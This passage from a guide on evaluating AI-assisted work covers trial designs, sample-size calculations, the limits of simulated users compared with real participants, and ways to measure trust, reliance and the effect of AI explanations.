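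Wang and Baiocchi extend this design to a "double wedge" that randomises people. Some always have the AI, some never do, some start at staggered dates, and others begin with it and lose it at staggered dates. Comparing these groups separates the effect of first use from the effect of getting used to the system:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

An overall gain of 6 points could be an immediate gain of 9 that has faded by 3, or an immediate gain of 2 that has grown by 4. If the gain is fading, people may need refresher training. If it is growing, it may help to let them practise before they use the system on real cases. The people who lose the AI also make it possible to test the effect of withdrawing it.

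The double wedge needs a much larger trial. Wang and Baiocchi simulated trials in which growing habit raises agreement by up to 10 points. Counting both bias and random error, the double wedge needed about 833 people to estimate the overall gain better than randomising cases would. For a rise of 5 points, it needed about 3,678. Few hospitals have that many radiologists. If a small trial is mainly meant to estimate the overall gain, it is usually better to assign each person to one arm, which uses people more efficiently for that purpose. The calculations also assume a fixed algorithm that recommends a single decision, so they apply only loosely to chatbots.

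### How many cases and how many people

For two arms of equal size, a standard approximation gives the number of independent cases per arm:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the success rates the team expects. The value of *z₁* is 1.96 if the team accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The value of *z₂* is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For people alone at 80% and people with the AI at 86%:

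n = 7.84 × (0.1600 + 0.1204) / 0.0036 ≈ 611 cases per arm

This assumes that every case gives fresh information, which is wrong when the same person handles many of them. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people. If each person handles *m* cases, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

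With 50 cases per person and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so each arm needs about 2,108 cases instead of 611, which takes 43 people. The next table shows what happens if the same trial gives each person more or fewer cases.

| Cases per person | Design effect | Cases per arm | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 611 | 611 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 886 | 89 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 2,108 | 43 |
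| 200 | 10.95 | 6,690 | 34 |

Going from 50 to 200 cases per person more than triples the total work but reduces the number of people needed by only nine per arm. Each arm needs at least 31 people however many cases each person handles, because 611 × 0.05 is about 30.6. A team that can recruit only ten specialists per arm therefore cannot compensate by giving each of them more cases.

The required sample size is also sensitive to ρ, which is usually a guess before the first trial. With 50 cases per person, a ρ of 0.10 instead of 0.05 raises the requirement to about 3,605 cases per arm. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers report the intraclass correlation, which would help the next team plan its trial. Answers can also be clustered by case. If all 43 people judge the same 50 cases, the trial has over 2,000 answers but only 50 cases' worth of evidence about how the AI performs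 on new cases.

When each person works both with and without the AI, differences in general skill largely cancel out, and clustering by person adds little to the required sample size. This is the main advantage of crossover trials and of randomising cases, but the team has to weigh it against the risk of carry-over between conditions.

Other aims need larger samples. Detecting the synergy of −4 points in the example takes about 1,030 cases per arm if each arm has its own set of cases, before any allowance for clustering. Testing whether the AI helps novices more than experts takes roughly four times the sample of the main comparison, according to *Principles and Guidelines*. *Principles and Guidelines* also proposes a stricter threshold for new claims about AI, a false-positive rate of 0.5% instead of 5%, which would raise the 611 cases to about 1,037. The stricter threshold seems worth the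 extra cases if other people will rely on the finding for years, but less so for a company that will repeat the test after the next update.

### Working without a human comparator

Some projects lack the resources for a control group. Carvajal Janke and colleagues, most of them at Cornell University, had this problem in a live project on vineyard diseases in California's Napa Valley. Certain viruses turn vine leaves red, and workers walk the rows looking for red leaves. The researchers gave past records on 296,489 vine positions to Aleks, a system of several AI agents, and asked it to build a model that forecasts where red leaves will appear. They didn't have the time or labour to build another model by hand for comparison.

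The researchers compared the forecasts with what the vineyard's own scouts, who had not seen the forecasts, found in autumn 2025. They then simulated different routes through the rows. One strategy without the model was to check every third row and search around any row with red leaves. After covering 45% of the vine positions, a scout using this strategy would have passed 85.8% of the newly recorded red-leaf positions on average. Adding the model to help choose rows would have raised this to 94.1%.

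This supports the conclusion that the model could have improved scouting in that area and season. Most of the benefit came from choosing which blocks of the vineyard to visit. The routes were simulated, so we don't know how closely real scouts would follow them. The study also can't show whether researchers would have built a better model themselves, or how much time Aleks saved them. Aleks finished the final model in 145 minutes, but there is no human time to compare that with.

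The team needed the independent scouting records because Aleks's own test was misleading. The test showed 97% accuracy, but Aleks had created artificial records before separating the training data from the test data, so the two were not independent. Half of the test records had red leaves, compared with 3% of the original records. At its standard cut-off, the model identified only 32 of the 869 positions with new red leaves in the 2025 records. Its ranking of the rows was still useful, but the team could learn this only by testing the model on the job it was meant for.

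The project did have a human comparator for a second task, choosing which vines to test for viruses. Aleks and the researchers each drew up a plan. The team managed to sample 41 of the 50 vines in Aleks's plan and 97 of the 100 in its own. Aleks gave no instructions for replacing missing or unsuitable vines. It also spread its 50 vines over 36 rows, while the researchers' 100 were in 10 rows. All five infected vines the team found were from the researchers' plan.

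The comparison is less informative than the number of vines suggests, because there was only one plan on each side and the vines therefore form two clusters. The researchers also knew the exact purpose of the sampling but deliberately left it out of the prompt, to see whether Aleks would infer it. Since no one revised Aleks's plan before using it, the comparison measures neither augmentation nor synergy. To measure those, the team would need several plans from researchers alone, from Aleks alone and from researchers working with Aleks, all written from the same brief.

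## Choosing participants: practitioners, volunteers or simulated users

The best participants for a workflow evaluation are usually the people who will use the system, doing the work they will use it for. These people are often scarce or expensive, so teams use trainees, paid online volunteers, or language models that play the user instead.

| Participants | What they can show | What they cannot show |
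|---|---|---|
| Working professionals | How the system affects people with the skills and habits of the job | How beginners or the public would manage |
| Trainees | How it affects people who are still learning, including whether they learn | How far experts would rely on it |
| Paid online volunteers | Whether members of the public can use it | How professionals would use it, or how people act when the problem is their own |
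| Simulated users | Whether the AI system copes with many different requests and conversations | Whether people pay attention, get tired, trust the system or learn |

### Professionals, trainees and paid volunteers

Participants' experience can greatly change the size of an effect. In the planted-error experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced mammogram readers much more often than very experienced ones. A hospital that tested only trainees would overestimate how often its senior radiologists would be misled. Professionals are therefore worth paying for if the claim is about professional work. If a team can recruit only a few professionals, it can use volunteers to find faults that take no expertise to notice, such as a confusing button, and save the professionals for the task itself.

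For a chatbot aimed at the public, volunteers are close to the intended users. Bean and colleagues recruited theirs so that each group in the medical trial resembled the UK population. The main weakness of volunteers is that they usually act out someone else's problem. They may misread the description of an order that a real customer would remember, or give up less easily than a customer whose own money is at stake, so the results can understate or overstate how well the chatbot would work for real customers. Volunteers are also a poor guide to how much staff would gain from AI, since crowdworkers show smaller gains in pooled data.

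Letting volunteers choose their task may lead to deeper conversations, since random tasks tend to produce shallow ones. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 crowdworkers about $20 an hour to work with nine AI assistants on maths problems or documents, and let them pick a problem or topic that interested them. Their experiences still varied widely. In about a third of the 34 cases where two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, only one reached the right answer.

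### How a simulated user works

Suppose a developer wants to test an AI agent that handles returns for an online shop. The developer writes a persona, such as a customer called Daiki Johnson who writes short messages, and a goal that the agent can't see, such as returning an air purifier. A language model receives both, along with the conversation so far, and writes the customer's next message. The agent replies, and the exchange continues until it reaches a limit or the model outputs a stop marker. A program can then check whether the shop's database contains the right return.

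Dou and colleagues write the central step as

yₜ ~ π(· | I, S, Hₜ₋₁)

where *yₜ* is the user's next message, π is the model that plays the user, *I* is what the user knows and wants, *S* is how the user writes, and *Hₜ₋₁* is the conversation up to that point. Anything the developer leaves out of *I* and *S* has to come from the model's training, which has mostly taught it to be a helpful assistant. With a detailed profile, a simulated conversation cost Dou and colleagues about ten cents, compared with $5 to $6.50 for a human one.

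The rule for when a simulated user stops affects what a test can measure. In τ-bench, a widely used customer-service benchmark, the simulated customer stops only when the assigned goal is met. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that this customer can't decide against the goal. The paper compared simulated shoppers with real purchase records and found that the simulation's distortion was concentrated among customers who ended up buying nothing. A shop therefore can't use this kind of test to learn how many customers its agent drives away.

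### Comparing simulated users with people

Bean and colleagues reran their medical trial with a language model as the patient. The model received a scenario and the trial's two questions, consulted one of the three chatbots, and stopped when it had answered both. They ran each of the ten scenarios ten times per chatbot, for a total of 300 conversations.

The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. The simulated patients named one in 60.7% of cases, while under 34.5% of the human participants' answers included one, so the simulation reproduced a little over half of the drop. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, against under 44.2% for people. However, the simulation did not show which scenarios people would find hard. When choosing what to do, if simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another,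 people scored only about 6 to 10 points higher, with wide margins of error. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' scores on each scenario were unrelated to people's. The simulated patients were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made the largest comparison so far of real and simulated users on a full agent benchmark. They had 451 online volunteers in the US play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks about flights and shopping, with three people per task, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time.

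The conversations suggest why. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were three words or shorter, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained a polite expression, compared with 15%. In the air-purifier task, the human customer typed a bare name and postcode, was unsure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o explained itself in full sentences and finished in three. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the simulators are too cooperative and create an "easy mode" for the agent. The gap between simulated and real customers may be even larger, because the researchers kept only human conversations that a language model had judged to be good role-play.

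Telling a simulated user to be difficult does not necessarily make it more realistic. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. Its politeness became more like people's, but it expressed doubt twice as often as they did, and its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The agent succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the four models' trouble following the task. A low agent success rate therefore does not show that a simulator is realistic.

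In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. They chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, based on how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five runs playing both agent and customer, so simulated success averaged 50% by design. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, but within the levels the two rates differed by 15.1 points on average. It succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with 60% simulated success. Some of the gap on the never-solved tasks would appear even with a perfect simulator, because an agent that fails a task five times may succeed on the sixth try. That is less likely to explain the gap on the 60% tasks, although each level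 had only three tasks.

The simulator also hid differences between groups of users. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Results differed from the simulation by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. The choice of simulator was another source of error. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when a newer Claude model replaced an older one as the simulated customer.

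Seshadri and colleagues then read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users. In the simulated-user conversations, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures and the user alone for 40.0%. In the human conversations, they blamed the agent alone for 24.5% and the user alone for 62.2%. Some of the human mistakes may have come from acting out written instructions. Still, a developer who read only the failures with simulated users would probably spend too much time on the agent's execution and too little on what confuses people.

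Newer simulators are better but still fall well short of behaving like real users. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) introduces UserLM-2.0, a small model trained to play users. It was the best simulator in the paper's tests, but only 46.2% of its conversations both stayed on task and sounded natural. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), the main GPT simulator reacted far less than real users did when an assistant challenged their position, though another GPT model and two Claude models came closer. The main simulator mostly objected when the assistant was wrong, and corrected the position it was supposed to hold. A simulated user that knows too much will catch errors that a person would miss, so a team can't use it to measure over-reliance. Simulated users can also miss errors that a person would catch. In one example from *On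 Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), the simulated user called a package of image files "perfect" although the agent had delivered no images.

### What a rank correlation of 0.7 means

A developer who only wants to know which of two assistants is better may not need an accurate success rate. A simulator that added 14 points to every assistant's success rate would still rank them correctly. The most encouraging evidence for using simulators to rank assistants comes from Dou and colleagues, who collected 909 conversations between people and assistants. They then had GPT-4o play the user and had a language model rate each assistant from 1 to 10, as the human users had done.

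When a basic prompt told the model to reason before each message, the Spearman rank correlation between simulated and human ratings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.61 for maths tutoring and 0.55 for documents. Adding profiles of individual users, with details such as message length and how they respond to feedback, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70.

A correlation of 0.7 leaves many mistakes. If both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, the share of pairs in the wrong order is

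share = 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π, where r = 2 sin(πρ/6)

For a rank correlation ρ of 0.7, *r* is about 0.717 and 24.6% of pairs are misordered, or about one in four. Tossing a coin would misorder half. Dou and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, which is based directly on pairs and implies that about one in five is misordered.

Dou and colleagues computed the correlation over 27 groups, each combining one of the nine assistants with one of three difficulty levels or document types, so these pairs are pairs of groups, not of assistants. Other levels of aggregation give very different results for the same simulators.

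| Level of comparison | Maths tutoring | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.88 | 0.37 |

Kendall's tau implies that, of the 36 possible pairs of the nine assistants, the simulator put 5 in the wrong order for tutoring and 13 for documents. It did poorly on documents because people rated seven of the nine assistants between 8.45 and 8.82 out of 10, so there was hardly any order to find. But developers often have to choose between candidates this close. The low correlations for single conversations mean that the simulator is also a poor guide to how a particular person will get on.

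Even these figures may be optimistic for new users, because Dou and colleagues derived each profile from a real person's conversation and then compared the simulation with that same person's rating. A team that wants similar profiles must first collect human conversations.

### What validation would allow

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue that a simulator's good match with people in one study does not justify using it without human participants in the next. They write about surveys and psychology experiments, but their argument also applies to workflow evaluations, because these also estimate how a change affects what people do.

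They give two conditions, drawn from other researchers' work, for simply replacing people with a model. The first is that the model's training data must not include scenarios of the kind under study. Otherwise the model may match people on familiar scenarios and fail on new ones. This condition is hard to check for commercial models because their developers rarely publish the training data.

The second condition is that the simulator's errors must not distort the quantity the study estimates. Suppose people get 80% of cases right alone and 86% with an AI system, while simulated users get 78% and 88%. Each simulated figure is off by only two points, and the errors average to zero, but the estimated gain is 10 points instead of 6. To rule out this distortion, a team would need the human results that the simulation was meant to replace.

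Hullman and colleagues see more promise in statistical calibration, which combines a small human sample with a large simulated one. One such estimate of an average is

estimate = H − λ(Sₕ − Sₗ)

where *H* is the average result of the people, *Sₕ* is the simulator's average on those same cases, *Sₗ* is its average on a much larger set of similar cases, and λ sets how much weight the simulation gets. Say that people succeed in 40% of cases, the simulator succeeds in 55% of the same cases, and it succeeds in 58% of the larger set. With λ = 1, the estimate is 40 − (55 − 58) = 43%. The simulator's 15-point exaggeration cancels out, and what remains is its information that the larger set is slightly easier.

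The method is sound if the two sets of cases come from the same population and the human sample is large enough, but so far it has only slightly reduced the number of human participants needed. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. If the same proportion held, a team with 100 participants could gain as much precision as it would from adding about 13 people.

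Simulating users is less risky when a team does it to decide what to test on people. Even then, it can suggest effects that studies with people don't find. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments using language models. Depending on the model, up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people were significant in the simulation.

### When to use simulated users

A team can use simulated users to look for faults, but it needs human participants to support claims about people. Simulated customers work well for checking whether an agent forgets an earlier request, breaks a refund policy under pressure, or fails to ask for a missing order number. These checks can run overnight after every update. An agent that fails with a cooperative simulated customer probably has a fault, although on the hardest tasks in Seshadri and colleagues' study, people sometimes succeeded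 where the simulation failed. Success with a cooperative simulated customer is weaker evidence that the agent will work in practice, because real customers are likely to be vaguer and less patient.

The team needs human participants to estimate the success rate in use, augmentation or synergy, and to find out whether users notice errors, stop checking, give up or lose skills. It also needs people from each group it makes claims about, because a simulator may represent some groups much worse than others.

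When a developer is ranking several versions of a system, simulated users can eliminate those that are clearly worse, but close results call for a test with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every area of use, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. If the assistant was trained with a simulated user, the test should include simulators that weren't used in training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that tests with unfamiliar simulators reproduced the performance gap that appeared when the trained assistants worked with real people.

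## Measuring trust and reliance

An evaluation has to establish whether participants follow the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Asking them how much they trust the system is quick, but Raees and Papangelis (2026) conclude in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that ratings of trust, confidence or usefulness do not show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. Of the 22 experiments on reliance they reviewed, 20 also collected opinions of this kind.

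### What a trust questionnaire predicts

Questionnaires predict behaviour to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a scale of trust and belief correlated with how often they followed the AI's recommendation (0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. People who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less, so a low score may come from a careful user as well as a dismissive one.

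A bigger problem is that people can follow more of an AI's advice without following the right advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with an AI's help, and then rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". Participants who reported more trust were more likely to accept advice that corrected their mistakes, but also more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. Both effects were small but statistically significant. A higher trust score can therefore go with better or worse decisions, depending on how often the AI is wrong.

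The questionnaire also has to specify whom or what people are rating. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) combined data from a simulated ultrasound scan and an academic-advising study, with 323 participants in total. When the human expert made a mistake, participants trusted the expert less, even though the mistake was corrected. Their trust in the AI changed comparatively little, and the effect on their trust in the expert and AI as a team was not significant. If a questionnaire asks about trust in "the system", participants could be rating the expert, the AI or the team.

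### Recording a first answer, the advice and a final answer

To measure reliance, researchers usually ask participants to judge a case without help, look at the AI's advice, and then confirm or change their answer. The researchers then compare both answers and the advice with the correct answer. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used a version of this procedure. Schemmer and colleagues explain that without the first answer, a researcher can't tell whether a participant adopted the AI's answer or had already reached it independently.

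The table breaks down the 1,000 invented cases used earlier. People alone get 800 right, the AI alone gets 900, and people with the AI get 860.

| First answer and advice | Cases | What people do next | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | Keep their answer | 720 |
| Only the AI right | 180 | Switch in 90, keep their wrong answer in 90 | 90 |
| Only the person right | 80 | Hold firm in 50, switch in 30 | 50 |
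| Both wrong | 20 | Keep their wrong answer | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 860 |

Schemmer and colleagues use only the 260 cases where the person and the AI disagree, and calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = correct switches / cases where only the AI was right = 90/180 = 50%

relative self-reliance = correct refusals / cases where only the person was right = 50/80 = 62.5%

Always choosing correctly between the person's answer and the AI's would get 980 cases right, 120 more than people do. In 90 of those 120 cases, people kept a wrong answer despite right advice (under-reliance), and in the other 30 they dropped a right answer for wrong advice (over-reliance). When the advice differs from their own answer, people follow it 50% of the time if it is right and 37.5% of the time (30 of 80) if it is wrong. The 12.5-point difference means they can tell good advice from bad, but not very well.

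Some studies define over-reliance differently. Ten of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review count every final answer that matches wrong advice. That definition adds the 20 cases that the person and the AI both got wrong, so over-reliance is 50 of the AI's 100 mistakes, or 50% instead of 37.5%. Ten others follow Schemmer and colleagues, who leave out cases where the AI only confirmed what the person already thought. The remaining two sort all combinations by whether the AI's influence was helpful or harmful.

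The two rates also show what it would take to beat the AI alone. The cases that people save by rejecting wrong advice have to outnumber those they lose by rejecting right advice:

relative self-reliance × 80 > (1 − relative AI reliance) × 180

The left side is 50 and the right side is 90, and the shortfall of 40 cases is the synergy of −4 points. If people still held firm in 50 of the 80 cases, they would have to accept correct advice in more than 130 of the 180 cases, or about 72%, to beat the AI.

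The procedure's main drawback is that people may be reluctant to change an answer they have committed to. Schemmer and colleagues suspect this is partly why their participants accepted so little correct advice. They also cite evidence that working alone first can reduce over-reliance, so the experiment may understate over-reliance on a product that shows its advice immediately. They mention predicting each first answer instead, with a model built from cases people solved without AI, but this is also an approximation. A team could also show the advice immediately to a random half of its participants. If that half's final accuracy differs from that of the participants who answered first, the two rates are a poor guide to the product in use.

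### Relying too little, or on the wrong advice

A person can follow too few of an AI's recommendations, or follow about the right number but choose the wrong ones. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that the usual counts of over-reliance and under-reliance mix these two problems. Information about the AI's overall accuracy may correct how often people follow it, but choosing the right recommendations requires help with judging individual cases, or more motivation to judge them.

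Guo and colleagues start with the reliance level, which is the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. In the example it is (90 + 30)/260, or 46%. The perfect referee's level is 180/260, or 69%, so people rely on the AI too little overall. Next, imagine someone who follows the AI in just as many disagreements, 120, but always picks ones where the AI is right. This person would get 720 + 120 + 80 = 920 cases right. The 120 lost cases then divide evenly:

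reliance loss = 980 − 920 = 60 cases

discrimination loss = 920 − 860 = 60 cases

To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that people and the AI together could gain over the better of the two alone. Here that is 980 − 900 = 80 cases, so each loss becomes 0.75. If the losses then add up to more than 1, people with the AI did worse than the better of the two alone.

Given the count of 90 against 30, accepting more advice would help staff up to a point, since following the AI in every disagreement would give 900 right answers. To get beyond 900, they would have to judge better which advice to follow. They already have some skill at this, because picking their 120 cases at random would have given about 846 right answers instead of 860.

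Since no real person could match the referee's 980, Guo and colleagues give two ways to estimate the best attainable result. One treats every outcome in the data as knowable, which gives an upper bound. The other groups similar cases and finds the best choice for each group, which gives a lower bound. If nothing distinguished one disagreement from another, the best policy would be to always follow the AI, and people's avoidable loss would be only 40 cases.

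Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, participants answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Nearly all of the shortfall from ideal performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal combination of the two would barely have outperformed the AI alone, so the experiment had little chance of finding synergy.

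In the third experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, participants who committed to an answer before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw it immediately. Having people answer first can therefore change both of the quantities that researchers use the procedure to measure. The method also assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the AI's, so it does not cover cases where someone averages the two estimates or rewrites half of an AI's draft.

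### Lee's four families of measures

Lee sorts these measures into four groups, by whether they describe what happened, how people used the AI, what went wrong, or what changed over time. Software can calculate most of them from a log of people's first answers, the AI's advice, people's final answers, and times.

| Family | Examples | Values in the 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Gain over people alone; gain over the AI alone; errors made although the person or the AI was right | +6 points; −4 points; 12% of cases |
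| Reliance and interaction | Share of right and of wrong advice accepted; changes to a right and to a wrong answer; time taken to accept or override | 90% and 50%; 9% and 3% of cases; needs timestamps |
| Safety and harm | Right answers that became wrong after the advice; high-risk cases where a person avoided an AI error; decisions reversed or escalated | 3% of cases; the rest need risk ratings and later records |
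| Learning and readiness | Match between confidence and correctness; changes in reliance between sessions; transfer to new tasks or model versions | Needs confidence ratings and repeated sessions |

The third family of measures links reliance to workplace rules. For example, if a hospital requires staff to refer certain cases to a senior doctor, Lee would check whether they follow the rule by counting how often they fail to refer those cases.

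Two of Lee's formulas need care. The reliance slope is meant to show how well people's acceptance of advice tracks its correctness:

reliance slope = share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted

Lee counts any match between the final answer and the advice as acceptance. People's final answers match right advice in 810 of 900 cases and wrong advice in 50 of 100, so the slope is 90% − 50% = 40 points. People who ignored the AI would get only 800 cases right, but their slope would be 60 points, because their answers would match right advice in 720 of 900 cases and wrong advice in 20 of 100. Calculating the slope on disagreements alone avoids this problem, giving 12.5 points for people who use the AI as in the example and zero for people who ignore it.

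The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

calibration gap = average of |confidence − result|

Suppose someone is right 86% of the time and always reports 86% confidence. The average gap between their confidence and the outcome, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, is 0.86 × 0.14 + 0.14 × 0.86, or about 0.24. Someone equally accurate who always claims to be certain has an average gap of only 0.14, so this formula favours overconfidence. Squaring each gap before averaging corrects this, giving about 0.12 for the first person and 0.14 for the second. A team can also group answers by stated confidence and check how many in each group were right.

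### Crediting an AI for deferring

The AI can make reliance easier by indicating when it is unsure and leaving the case to a person. Ordinary accuracy doesn't reflect this, because an uncertain wrong answer counts the same as a confident one. *Deference-Aware Evaluation for Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, counts an appropriate deferral as correct and only confident wrong answers as failures. It tested six leading models on deciding which of 2,729 studies belonged in systematic reviews. The model that ranked first on standard measures, which prioritize finding relevant studies, was among the weakest once confident errors counted. It had found many relevant studies by confidently including too many studies overall, and it almost never deferred.

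In the running example, suppose the AI defers on 100 of the 1,000 cases, including 60 of the 100 it would have got wrong. It makes 40 confident errors on the 900 cases it answers, so its score rises from 90% to 96%. The number of cases the whole workflow gets right also depends on how well people handle the deferred cases. If they get 80 of the 100 right, the workflow gets 860 + 80 = 940 right. If those cases are hard for people too and they get only 60 right, the total is 920. Deferring also takes up people's time. Unless the definition of an appropriate deferral is strict, a model could score 100% by deferring on everything, so the share of cases it defers should always appear next to the score.

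### Tracking calibration during use

All the measures so far need a set of cases with known answers, and most teams calculate them after the experiment. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to follow trust calibration while people were working. They built a chatbot for tasks in hiring, corporate finance and law that keeps two running estimates between 0 and 1, one for the user's trust and one for the system's trustworthiness:

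trust gap = estimated human trust − estimated system trustworthiness

The estimate of human trust is based about 85% on whether the user accepts or rejects the chatbot's responses and about 15% on the user's ratings. The estimate of trustworthiness starts from the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and changes when a hidden observer records a fault or a correction. If trust exceeds trustworthiness by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the scenario, the system classes the user as over-trusting and shows a warning to check the output. If trust falls short by the same margin, the system classes the user as under-trusting and shows a message encouraging them to rely on the chatbot.

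In one legal session, the user's trust began at 0.658 and the system's estimate at 0.925, a gap of −0.267. The observer then introduced two faults, which lowered the system's estimate to 0.492. The user's trust had meanwhile risen to 0.876, making the gap +0.384. At the next step, the user's trust fell to 0.650 and the gap shrank to +0.158. Part of the +0.384 gap came from timing, because the system's estimate changes before the user sees the faulty response.

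The study had 15 participants and 144 recorded steps. Estimated human trust did not change after 16 of the 25 faults. The warnings also had little visible effect. When over-trusting users saw only a warning, their estimated trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 occasions. Correcting the chatbot's response narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust, but this is weak evidence about the users because the system's estimate is designed to rise whenever the observer records a correction.

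Ding and colleagues acknowledge faults in their design. All 15 sessions began in "under-trust" because the benchmark score was higher than any participant's initial trust. A benchmark of general knowledge is also poor evidence of how well a chatbot handles a particular legal task. The legal scenario had the strictest threshold because mistakes there seemed most serious, yet it triggered the fewest responses because its gaps were smaller. The formulas for the two estimates were rough choices, and no one has checked that a given value means the same thing in both. For now, *CRiDiT* is more useful as a list of problems to solve than as an instrument. A team that can mix cases with known answers, such as planted errors, into the work could instead track how often people follow right and wrong advice over the latest few dozen cases.

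### What explanations and confidence displays change

Developers often add explanations to help people notice when the AI is wrong. In experiments, explanations have more often led people to accept more of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong. *PaperTrail* (2026) and *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) both cite an earlier study in which explanations from language models increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

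In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants saw the AI's verdict on each hotel review along with highlighting of the words that had most influenced it. Their relative AI reliance was 38.9%, compared with 29.6% for those who saw only the verdict, a difference on the border of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was similar in the two groups, at 69.5% and 71.9% respectively. So the highlighting seems to have reduced under-reliance without clearly affecting over-reliance. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of reviews with right and wrong AI verdicts, and participants were not significantly more accurate with the AI than they had been alone.

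Other kinds of explanation can do more harm. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples of similar cases produced higher relative AI reliance than highlighted features did, but lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation.

An overall score can rise even when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance, meaning accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people correctly overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, which is not a significant difference. The paper notes that the overall gain does not show that explanations help people distinguish right advice from wrong.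 In the 1,000 cases, suppose an explanation made people follow the AI in an additional 10% of disagreements, whether or not it was right. They would get 18 more cases right and 8 more wrong, raising accuracy from 86% to 87%, but the gap between how often they followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice would still be 12.5 points.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, and then its explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not improve accuracy beyond the prediction alone. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes similar experiments with 301 people, in which longer explanations increased confidence in the AI's answers but not the ability to spot wrong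 ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, each extra point of confidence in a participant's first answer was also associated with 42% lower odds of adopting conflicting advice. That is sensible when the confidence is justified, but overconfident people will reject advice they need.

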